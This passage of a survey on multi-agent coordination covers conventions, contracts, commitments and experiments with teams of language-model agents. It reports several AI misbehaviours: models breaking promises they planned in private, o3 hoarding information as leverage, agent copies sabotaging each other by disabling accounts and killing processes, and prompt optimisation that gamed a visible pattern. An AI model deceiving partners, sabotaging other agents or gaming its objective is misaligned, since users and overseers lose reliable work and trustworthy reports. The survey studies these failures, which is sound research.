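Malenfant varied the fee and the share, and estimated the share at which each model began to help more than half the time. This estimate differed from the predicted threshold by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 helped more than half the time throughout. Fable 5 paid in 97.9% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the partner. A designer therefore cannot assume that a language model will maximise the payoff in its instructions, and a payment scheme that depends on this may work for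 one model but not another.

Malenfant also used an automatic method to optimize the models' prompts for the game's overall score. For Muse Spark, the team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of decisions in which agents paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompt relied on the fact that the dangerous option always had the highest visible value. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

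His alternative, CREDIT, trains on pairs of cases that look identical but have different hidden dangers, so that no visible pattern can replace the paid information. It replays each case with and without the payment and credits the payment with the difference in outcome, minus its cost. With the resulting prompts, models kept using paid information when the pattern changed. Muse Spark and Claude Opus completed every stage of the task almost perfectly, while the smaller open models often bought the information but failed to act on the warnings.

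## Conventions, commitments and contracts

Components that understand their situation perfectly can still fail to act well together, for two reasons. First, there may be several good joint actions, and the components have to settle on the same one. Second, they may agree on a joint action that each would rather abandon once the others have gone along with it. A shared rule solves the first problem, because no component gains by breaking it alone. The second problem calls for a *commitment*, which restricts a component's later choices in a way the others can rely on.

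### Conventions and social laws

A *convention* is a rule, known to all the components in advance, that selects one joint action when several would work. Suppose two robots need to charge at two docks. Either way of giving each robot its own dock is worth 10 to the team, and a collision is worth nothing. In 1996, Craig Boutilier described a convention that works whenever components share a reward. The designer numbers the components and lists each component's actions in a fixed order. Every component finds all the best joint actions, keeps those in which component 1 takes the earliest action on its list, narrows these down in the same way for component 2, and continues until one is left. If dock 1 is first on robot 1's list, robot 1 takes dock 1 and robot 2 takes dock 2, without exchanging messages.

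This only works if all the components find the same set of best joint actions. If a small error leads robot 2 to value the other assignment at 10.1, robot 2 has no tie to break and heads for dock 1, where robot 1 is also going. A fixed role, such as "robot 1 always uses dock 1", avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the robots' estimates, but it wastes time whenever robot 1 is next to dock 2.

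Components can also reach a convention by trial and error. Suppose each robot picks a dock at random until they end up at different docks. Both then keep their choices. Each attempt succeeds half the time, so the chance that they still have no convention after five attempts is 1 in 32.

A *social law* forbids some actions so that any combination of the remaining ones is safe. If every robot must keep left, each can plan its route without working out what the others will do. But the law also rules out some useful actions, such as overtaking in an empty corridor. A robot in a hurry may gain by breaking it, so a social law, unlike a pure convention, needs enforcement.

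### Moving in sequence

Components that can observe one another can choose in turn. In the climbing game, components that choose simultaneously can get stuck at a reward of 7 when 11 is available. If the row component moves first and the column component sees its choice, the best replies to the three rows earn 11, 7 and 5, so the row component takes row 1. This requires the first component to predict the second one's reply correctly, and in a large team the last component has to wait for all the others. If the components have different objectives, the order also affects what each one gets. For example, when two robots both prefer the nearer dock, the first to choose gets it.

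Taking turns does not solve the second problem. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two components can cooperate or defect, and each has these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Each component earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. If one moves first, the second still earns more by defecting, whatever the first chose, so the first defects too.

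### Joint intentions

Commitments also matter when components share a goal, because the components may learn different things about it. Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* repeats an example from the AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by following the same signs, but they are not working as a team like the drivers in a convoy, who have a common goal.

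In Cohen and Levesque's theory of *joint intentions*, a team is jointly committed to a goal under three conditions:

- The members mutually believe that they have not yet achieved the goal.
- They mutually know that they all want to achieve it.
- They mutually believe that each member will keep the goal until they all know that it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant.

A belief is mutual if everyone holds it, everyone believes that everyone holds it, and so on. Under the third condition, a member that privately discovers that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless can stop pursuing it but must tell the rest of the team. For example, a convoy driver who learns that the destination has closed can leave the convoy but must tell the other drivers why.

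Nicholas Jennings made the rules for dropping commitments even more central. He called these rules "conventions", a different use of the word from Boutilier's. His account of *joint responsibility* separates a team's commitment to its goal from its commitment to a shared plan, because dropping each one calls for different actions. If the plan fails, the team can look for another, but if the goal becomes impossible, the team should stop. Jennings built the account into GRATE*, a system for managing electricity transport.

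### STEAM and the cost of messages

Tambe turned to joint intentions after hand-written coordination plans failed repeatedly in a military flight simulator. In one run, a scout helicopter crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander ended an engagement and flew home alone, leaving the others at the battle position. Adding a special plan for each failure did not help much, because new failures kept appearing.

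Tambe's replacement, STEAM, is a set of 283 general rules. Before a team activity starts, the leader announces it and waits until every member has confirmed. No member can end the activity without telling the others why. The designer also specifies how the activity depends on each role. If scouting is essential and the scout crashes, the team infers that the activity is now impossible. It then looks for a member that can take over scouting without abandoning something equally essential. If no member can, the team returns home.

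Telling the others everything would take too many messages, so a STEAM agent communicates only if

τ × C_m > C_c,

where τ is the probability that the others don't already know, C_m is the cost of acting on different beliefs, and C_c is the cost of the message. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the others have missed an enemy tank, a mix-up would cost 100, and a message costs 2. The expected loss from silence is 10, so the agent sends the message. If it has only passed a visible landmark and a mix-up would cost 5, the expected loss is 0.5 and the agent stays silent. STEAM itself used rough levels such as "low" and "high" instead of exact numbers.

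Tambe compared this version with one that always communicated and one that rarely did. The version that always communicated needed 10 to 20 times as many messages for the same mission, and its simulation could no longer run in real time with more than six or seven agents. The version that rarely communicated failed the attack mission, with the helicopters stuck on the way to the battle position. It completed a transport mission with one or two messages, but failed when the transport helicopters arrived late. STEAM avoided almost all of the earlier failures, and all of its rules carried over to the transport missions. Only 38% of its rules were in use in simulated football, where agents had trouble recognising one another's plays.

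The pilots in these tests shared a goal and accepted their leader's choice when they disagreed. A component with its own objective might instead declare a goal impossible so that it could stop working on it. Its duty to tell the others would then help them only to the extent that they could check its report.

### A contract for the prisoner's dilemma

A contract can change the payoffs so that each component wants to do what they agreed. Suppose both components in the prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which a lone defector must transfer 2.5 to the other. Their payoffs become:

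| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 2.5 |
| Defect | 2.5 | 1 |

Cooperating is now each component's best choice whatever the other does. Any transfer above 2 would work, because a lone defector gains 5 − 3 = 2 over mutual cooperation. Both components have reason to sign because each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it. When both cooperate, neither pays the transfer.

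It matters that the contract requires both signatures. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that payments do not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each side commits to them on its own.

### Contracts between reinforcement learners

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) extended this idea to agents that act over many steps. One agent proposes a contract that specifies how much reward the agents will transfer to one another in each state and for each combination of actions. The transfers sum to zero, and any agent can veto the contract. After signing, the agents can still take any action, but the contract changes their rewards.

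In the game Cleanup, for example, agents get a reward for eating apples, which grow only if somebody removes waste from a river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents don't clean. No agent would sign a contract that only obliged it to clean, because it would be worse off. But an agent may sign one that pays it for each piece of waste it removes, and the others can fund the payments from their reward for the extra apples.

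Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can see the full state and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest possible total reward. An equilibrium is *subgame-perfect* if no agent could gain by deviating at any point in the game, which rules out empty threats. The agent that proposes the contract must leave every other agent at least as well off as without one and can keep the rest, so its own reward is highest when the total is highest.

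The experiments covered five games with two, four and eight agents. Ordinary training with contracts worked in simple games but did less well in complex ones, where agents settled on poor contracts before they had learned how to act under better ones. The researchers' method, MOCA, first trains the agents to act under randomly chosen contracts, then freezes this behaviour and trains them to propose and accept contracts. In the three complex games, MOCA at least matched a single controller that chose all the actions, except in a two-agent game with so many apples that there was hardly a dilemma. In several cases it did better, which shows that the controller's score was not the best possible. The controller had to learn over a number of joint actions that grows exponentially with the number of agents.

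The designers decided in advance which behaviour each contract would pay for, and left the agents to set only one number, such as a payment between 0 and 0.2 per piece of waste. The theorem also depends on having a single proposer. With two, an agent may behave badly before the other's turn to propose, in order to be paid more for its agreement.

### Who keeps the gain

In the equilibrium of Christoffersen and colleagues, the proposer keeps the entire gain from the contract. The *coco value*, short for cooperative–competitive value, is a way to divide the gain that does not depend on who proposes. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduced it in 2013 for two players who can make binding agreements and payments. If A and B are the two players' payoffs for a joint action, it splits the game into two parts:

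- a team game, in which both get (A + B)/2;
- a competitive game, in which player 1 gets (A − B)/2 and player 2 gets the opposite.

Each player receives the best payoff in the team game plus what it would get if both played the competitive game optimally.

Suppose we change one entry in the prisoner's dilemma, so that mutual defection gives component 1 a payoff of 2.5 and component 2 a payoff of 0.5. The best result of the team game is still 3, from mutual cooperation. In the competitive game, both defect, which gives component 1 a score of (2.5 − 0.5)/2 = 1. The coco value is therefore 3 + 1 = 4 for component 1 and 3 − 1 = 2 for component 2. Both cooperate, and component 2 transfers 1 to component 1. Each ends up 1.5 better off than without a deal. If component 1 could make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, it would keep 5.5 and leave component 2 with 0.5.

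The value is quick to compute from the payoffs, and researchers have extended it to reinforcement learning with side payments. It is difficult to extend to more than two players because the conditions that define it then contradict a mild extra condition on players who contribute nothing.

### Committing first

In *Stackelberg* games, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. Suppose one component writes code and another can check it. The first number in each cell is the reviewer's payoff and the second is the coder's:

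| | Careful code | Careless code |
|---|---|---|
| Check | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Skip the check | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Checking always costs the reviewer 1, so without a commitment the reviewer skips the check, the coder is careless, and both get 1. If the reviewer commits to checking, the coder is careful and the reviewer gets 2. The reviewer does even better by committing to check at random 51% of the time. Careful work is then still slightly better for the coder, and the reviewer gets 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.49 on average. The coder's payoff falls to 0.51, from 1 without a commitment, so a leader's commitment can make the follower worse off.

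Once the code is written, the reviewer would gain by skipping the check, so the coder needs some reason to believe that the reviewer can't break its commitment. A commitment to check at random is especially hard to verify, because a single skipped check is consistent with checking 51% of the time.

Committing to a single action does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. If one component commits to cooperating, the other defects and leaves the first with nothing. To help, a commitment has to depend on what the other component does.

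### Commitment by readable source code

Components can make such conditional commitments if each submits a program that can read the other's source code before acting. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called an equilibrium between such programs a *program equilibrium*. In the prisoner's dilemma, both components can submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect." Both then get 3. A component that submitted anything else would face a defector and get at most 1, so neither gains by changing its program alone.

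This program is fragile, because two versions that differ by a single space would defect against each other. A program could instead simulate the other and copy its choice, but two programs that simulate each other never finish. In Caspar Oesterheld's solution, each program has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. Reading the other component's code is also less informative when that component is a neural network, because its behaviour is hard to predict from its parameters. And each component needs proof that the program it has read is the one that will run.

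A trusted *mediator* can achieve the same result without readable code. The components can delegate their choice to the mediator, which cooperates for both if both delegate and defects for a component that delegates alone. With the payoffs above, delegating is never worse than defecting directly, and it earns 3 instead of 1 when the other component also delegates.

### Enforcement, verification and repetition

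Contracts, programs and mediators all need enforcement. A designer who trains the components can provide it simply by changing their rewards. Deployed agents from different owners need an outside party that can move money, block actions or impose penalties.

The contract can enforce the transfer of 2.5 only if someone can verify which component defected. If the outcome shows only that some component defected, the contract cannot charge the right one. Christoffersen and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem by letting contracts depend on every agent's action, or by assuming that the next state reveals who deviated.

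Repetition can make a promise credible without an outside enforcer. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma continues after each round with probability 0.8, and each component cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Continued cooperation is worth 3 / (1 − 0.8) = 15 in total. Defecting now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 4 = 9. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile, and remains so as long as the probability of another round is at least 0.5. If the components know which round is the last, defecting is best in that round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that operators can start and stop AI agents at will, so an agent may not have a lasting reputation to protect.

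Tewolde and colleagues compared several of these mechanisms on six language models, which they told to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. In the table below, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After switching |
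|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' own past rounds | 32% | Not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories too | 23% | Not measured |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

In theory, every mechanism except the simpler form of reputation can support full cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the simpler form can do so only in a Nash equilibrium. The large differences therefore reflect how the models used the mechanisms. Contracts worked well partly because the models proposed them and voted on which to use, so one good proposal was enough for the whole group. Weaker models often failed to delegate to a good mediator, but usually accepted a good contract. The near-perfect scores in the last column come from a choice among six fixed models, so they don't show how the mechanisms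 would fare against a model trained to exploit them.

### Promises by language models

Language models often break their promises when nothing enforces them. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models and then let each model choose its action in private. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, and most models usually did so without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

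This figure is weak evidence of how often models would betray a partner in practice, because the models had not chosen the promises and the experiment covered every possible combination of them, including foolish ones. In two of the six games, whenever a model gained by breaking its promise, the group was no worse off. For instance, if everyone has promised to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it is less than half full, staying at home is sensible.

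In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made an announcement and then acted. The rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game, ranging from 0% to 61.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, from 15.3% to 96.7% for GPT-5.2, and from 10.2% to 98.6% for Llama 4 Maverick. Where rates were highest, agents had already written more than 90% of the departures into their private plans.

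Broken announcements were sometimes harmless. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each of them to order an expensive meal at the others' expense. Groups of Llama agents announced expensive meals but ordered cheap ones, and earned 2.99 each, close to the cooperative payoff of 3. GPT agents also broke nearly all their announcements, but they ordered expensive meals and earned 2.

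Mixing models created a more serious problem. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced cheap ones, but the others ordered expensive meals anyway. Llama did slightly worse when it announced last, after seeing all the other announcements. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude with GPT, both models soon learned to announce their expensive orders truthfully. This made the agents predictable, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they still did not cooperate and their payoffs stayed at 2.

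Models also behave differently in the same setting. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents decide how much to contribute to a shared pool. Qwen made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3% of them, about ten times the rate of any other model. Grok contributed little in the basic version of the game but rarely deceived the other agents about it.

### Contracts by language models

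Wyse and colleagues tested whether contracts help. Two copies of the same model cross a board of coloured squares, and each needs chips that the other holds. They can promise to supply the chips for each other's later moves. Without a contract, the six models failed to keep these promises 32% of the time on average, ranging from 1% for Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures may have been due to bad planning, since a player that had run out of chips also counted as breaking its promise.

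In one version, the players negotiated in ordinary language, and a separate model turned their agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically. This raised the average total reward from 77% to 89% of the maximum. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model read the negotiation at every turn to decide whether the agreement covered a move. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with the code version, 61% with no contract and 46% with the ordinary-language version.

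Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually slightly too few to reach the goal. The players still needed to trade, but they proposed fewer than half as many further deals under the ordinary-language contract as under the contract in code, and often gave the contract as their reason. The vague agreements may therefore have given them a false sense of security. On boards where one player could succeed alone, the contracts in code raised the weaker player's reward by 68% but brought the stronger player no significant benefit, so a stronger player had little reason to sign.

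### When circumstances change

The board in these games never changed after the players signed. Wyse and colleagues warn that precise contracts may work less well when nobody can foresee every outcome. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) provides some evidence of this difficulty from a simulation in which two language-model agents negotiate a catering contract and then carry it out. The agents wrote feasible and mutually beneficial contracts when the simulation had little or no randomness, but struggled when it had a lot.

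A small change in payoffs can make a contract with fixed terms ineffective. If the payoff for defecting alone in the prisoner's dilemma rises from 5 to 6, a transfer of 2.5 leaves a lone defector with 3.5, which is more than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The contract then no longer prevents defection.

A commitment can also hold when it should not. Suppose one robot has agreed to deliver a part that would raise a second robot's utility by 5. Delivery normally lowers the first robot's utility by 2, but a blocked corridor increases that loss to 12. If the first robot cannot withdraw from the agreement, it delivers anyway, and their combined utility falls by 7. A joint intention would also bind it to deliver, because delivery is still possible and the second robot still has a use for the part.

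One remedy is to let a component withdraw for a fee, an idea Christoffersen and colleagues mention from earlier work. If the fee equals the other robot's loss of 5, the first robot withdraws when the corridor is blocked and delivers when it is clear. With a fee of 1, it would withdraw even on normal days, when delivery would create a gain of 3. With a fee of 20, it would still make the wasteful delivery when the corridor is blocked. The right fee depends on what the part is worth to the other robot. If only that robot knows the value, it can gain by exaggerating it, the same problem VCG payments address.

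## How teams of language-model agents coordinate in practice

In most teams of language-model agents, a user sets a goal and a developer divides the work through prompts, roles and shared files, without contracts or payments. The agents are often copies of one model, but they can still have different objectives because each acts on its own prompt and on what it has read so far. For example, an agent told to finish the login page has a different objective from one told to finish the website.

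### Who holds the decision

In many teams, a lead agent assigns the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a research system in which Claude Opus 4 analyses a request, chooses a strategy and starts several Claude Sonnet 4 agents that search in parallel. The lead decides what the team does, and each sub-agent's local objective is the brief it receives. If the brief leaves out something the user cares about, the sub-agent has no reason to look for it.

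Larger teams add layers of leads. In an example from Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra*, the top agent passes on the brief "Build the search feature", and a feature lead divides it among three specialists. The top agent never sees the details, so it has less text to process. But two leads can make incompatible decisions without either noticing. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* describes this problem at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor's planner agents break a goal into tasks, and worker agents write the code. Two planners sometimes built the same idea in different places and ways. Cursor responded by having agents record their decisions in shared design documents, with compiler-checked links from the code.

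In other teams, agents claim tasks from a shared board. Claude Code's experimental Agent Teams feature, which Osmani also describes, has messaging, file locks and a task list that tracks which tasks depend on others. The joint action is whatever combination of tasks the agents claim, so no single agent decides it. Each agent's local objective is its current task.

A task board has to prevent double claims, because copies of a model tend to make the same choice. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 created a code branch with the same name, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Identical drones that must choose different altitudes face the same difficulty. A database solves this problem by giving each task to the first agent that claims it. Without such a mechanism, copies can also overload a shared resource. In one run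 of another experiment, agents managing job queues sent a system 2.4 million requests, of which it accepted 117.

In a third kind of team, every agent produces its own work and a checker decides what to keep. Anthropic searched for software vulnerabilities this way, using 45 agents that had identical prompts and reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent ruled on whether each finding was valid and new. Each agent's local objective in such a team is in effect to get its work accepted, so qualities that the checker doesn't test can suffer. The checker can also slow the team down, as in an earlier Cursor system where an agent that integrated all the code created more bottlenecks than it removed.

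### Agents that discuss and vote

Agents can also debate. Each proposes an answer, reads the others' answers and may revise its own. They then decide by majority vote. As in an ensemble, the vote doesn't help if most of the agents share an error.

Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know the same three facts in favour of Ann, and each also knows one fact in favour of Ben that the others don't. If every fact counts equally, Ben is the better choice by four facts to three. But each agent starts with three facts for Ann and one for Ben, so if they vote without sharing what they know, they all choose Ann.

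In what psychologists call a hidden profile, the facts that every member of a group knows favor the worse option, and the facts that favor the better one are split among the members. Anthropic ran 400 such episodes for each of several Claude models, with groups of four agents that discussed the options and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, while the other models scored between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Choosing at random between two options would score 50%, so for most of the models, discussion failed to undo the bias in the facts every agent had from the start.

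Telling agents to trust one another more would help here but cause harm elsewhere. In a related experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from its contradictions with the others. As the liar lied more often, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A good debater has to judge whether a lone colleague's report is true before accepting or rejecting it.

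### Agents with incompatible instructions

If agents' prompts conflict, no discussion can produce a joint action that satisfies all of them. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. None initially knew about the others. The copies of every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose, and responded with sabotage. They disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' programs.

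Outcomes depended on the model. Of 120 episodes with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, whereas most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. But the more capable Mythos models often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to let the winner of a performance contest keep the program. The losers kept this commitment, which meant giving up what their users had asked for. In one case, the agent working in the language Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but were likely to favour Rust.

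These agents had three local objectives but no objective for the system as a whole. In many of the successful episodes, they explained the conflict and asked a human to intervene, which was the only way to find out which language the program should use.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

Agents that share an objective can also fail to help one another. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative*, tested this with a game played by ten copies of a model. At the start, 100 pieces of information are divided among the agents. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four specific pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can ask for pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like. The sender loses nothing by sending a piece and keeps its copy.

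Each agent has instructions to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system. The game also credits each agent with $10,000 for every task it submits. Sending a piece doesn't change the sender's own revenue, so an agent that cared only about its own revenue would be indifferent to helping, while one that followed its instructions would always help.

The best strategy is to ask every holder for every missing piece, send whatever others ask for, and submit as soon as possible. A task then takes two rounds, so ten agents with two tasks each at a time should finish about 200 tasks in 20 rounds. A program that followed this strategy finished 204 on average.

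To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the communication at a time. In one version, the system sends every useful request and the agents only have to answer. A low score then points to unwillingness to share. In the other version, the system answers every request truthfully, and the agents have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks. A low score then points to inability. The scores below are percentages of the 204 tasks:

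| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

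OpenAI's o3 could clearly play the game, since it reached 94.9% when the system answered its requests, but it had trouble sharing. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well but was poor at making them or at submitting tasks.

The agents' private reasoning supports this interpretation of o3. Yadav and colleagues found explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39.3% of o3's recorded thoughts, but in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one thought, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and no reason to bargain.

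It is less clear that o3-mini is unwilling to share. Yadav and colleagues class it as unwilling because it scored only 17.2% with automated requests, but in the normal game it scored 50.4% and answered 94.6% of the requests it received. A fixed unwillingness to share would not explain why its team did much worse with automated requests. The automated system asks every holder for every missing piece in every round, so o3-mini may have struggled with the number of requests, or may have shared less when it no longer had to ask for anything itself.

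Three simple changes improved most models' results. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece of information nearly tripled o3's output, to about half of the maximum. Stating the best strategy in the prompt doubled GPT-5-mini's output. Hiding the other agents' revenues and some of the shared history more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output but reduced Claude Sonnet 4's by 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that payments help unwilling models and explicit strategies help incapable ones. The results only partly support this, because GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which they class as unwilling, both gained more from the explicit strategy than from the payment. That strategy also tells models to send information on request, so it addresses unwillingness too.

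In the paper's experiment, a model's general capability had almost no correlation with its score. The experiment included only eight models, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation. All eight are also at least a year old.

### The cost of splitting a task

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse agents score in pairs than alone, using 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent can usually solve. The information game cannot measure this loss because it has no single-agent version. In the team version of each puzzle, two agents each see part of it, such as the left or right half of a maze, and exchange messages until one of them ends the conversation. The *collaboration tax* is the single agent's average score minus the pair's. A model that scores 0.9 alone and 0.6 as a pair has a collaboration tax of 0.3, which is a third of its single-agent score.

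In principle, a pair could do as well as a single agent, because one agent could copy its half of the puzzle into a message and the other could then solve the puzzle alone. The pair had up to 50 exchanges to do this, while the single agent got one attempt and one chance to revise it, so a lack of computation doesn't explain why pairs do worse.

Sun and colleagues tested 11 models, from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro down to small models such as Qwen3-8B. The weakest models scored about half as much in pairs as they did alone, and the loss shrank steadily as capability rose. Every model lost most on spatial puzzles, less on questions about relationships, and least on puzzles such as scheduling, where the answer must satisfy a list of constraints. On the constraint puzzles, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did slightly better than one agent.

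Sun and colleagues collected 700 descriptions of failed conversations, sorted them into 16 themes, and grouped these into four stages at which a conversation can go wrong:

- *Grounding*: an agent states something that neither agent's information supports. In one street map, Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns, and the pair planned its route around walls that did not exist.
- *Querying*: an agent does not ask for what it lacks. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini took turns announcing clues to a logic puzzle without asking a single specific question, and got one of 12 answers right.
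- *Integration*: the agents do not combine their information before deciding. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed on the first move in a maze and then ended the conversation.
- *Re-derivation*: an agent accepts its partner's answer without working through it. In another maze, one agent proposed a route and ended the conversation in the same message, so its partner never retraced the route.

About two-thirds of the failures involved problems at more than one stage. In one in eight, the automated judge found no problem at any stage, so the list does not cover everything that goes wrong.

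Adding four instructions to the prompt, one for each stage, recovered 38% of the tax on average. Removing the instruction to re-derive the answer reduced the recovery to 10%, while removing the instruction to integrate made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues conclude that different kinds of puzzle have different weak points, but the results for each kind are too uncertain to establish this.

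In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a broader taxonomy of failures by studying complete agent systems instead of puzzles. They based it on 150 traces, or records of systems at work, and applied it to more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks. Its 14 types of failure fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, such as agents ignoring their roles; misalignment between agents, such as withholding information; and inadequate checking of the result. The last two groups overlap heavily with the failures in the puzzles and the information game.

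### Teams and single agents at equal cost

A team of agents can outperform a single agent by doing more work, even if coordination makes it less efficient. Anthropic's 2025 multi-agent research system did 90.2% better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the number of tokens used explained about 80% of the variation in performance in Anthropic's tests. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from extra computation, which a single agent could also have used.

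The search for software vulnerabilities comes closer to a comparison at equal cost. Anthropic compared its 45 communicating agents with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview:

| Method | Tokens | Vulnerabilities | Tokens per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 6.5 million | 21 | 310,000 |
| Communicating agents | 27 million | 266 | 102,000 |

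Anthropic considers the communicating and independent agents comparably efficient at finding vulnerabilities in the core code, where the communicating agents used roughly 200,000 tokens per vulnerability. Across all the code, the communicating agents appear three times as efficient, but they found about half of their vulnerabilities outside the core code, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Communication may have helped mainly by letting agents choose where to search and specialise in certain kinds of flaw. The two groups found only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so someone who wants to find as many as possible has reason to use both.

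How a team is organised can matter as much as whether there is a team. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave 23 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark to agents running GPT-6.1 Sol. Independent agents solved 8 problems (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and a team that worked in phases solved 18 (78%). A simple system tends to stick to one line of reasoning, while the phased system explores alternatives and has a team check each promising answer. The model was the same throughout, so a stronger model cannot explain the improvement, although a larger computing budget could account for part of it.

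### Proving Fermat's Last Theorem with a thousand agents

Teams had two members in the puzzles and ten in the information game. By late 2026, some teams were a hundred times larger and completed projects that no single agent had managed. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, and dozens of Claude agents rewrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In 11 days they wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses.

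The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic's account of the project, the agents made some early progress but lost track of what the team had done and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated work. The project succeeded after the agents switched to Prove2Me, a platform that maintains a graph of all the statements to be proved and the smaller statements each one depends on. Agents could query the graph for unproved statements that were ready to work on, and could search plain-language descriptions of earlier results and reuse them. People gave little direction. Anthropic's technical write-up describes occasional comments on priorities, and the only Lean code that people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

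In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported a second proof, written by 1,000 agents running an early version of that model. The team worked without Prove2Me or a researcher directing it. It finished in 28.7 hours, used a third as many tokens as the first effort, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Each worked on its own virtual machine, and all had access to a shared database and code repository. The developers told the lead to divide up the work but not how.

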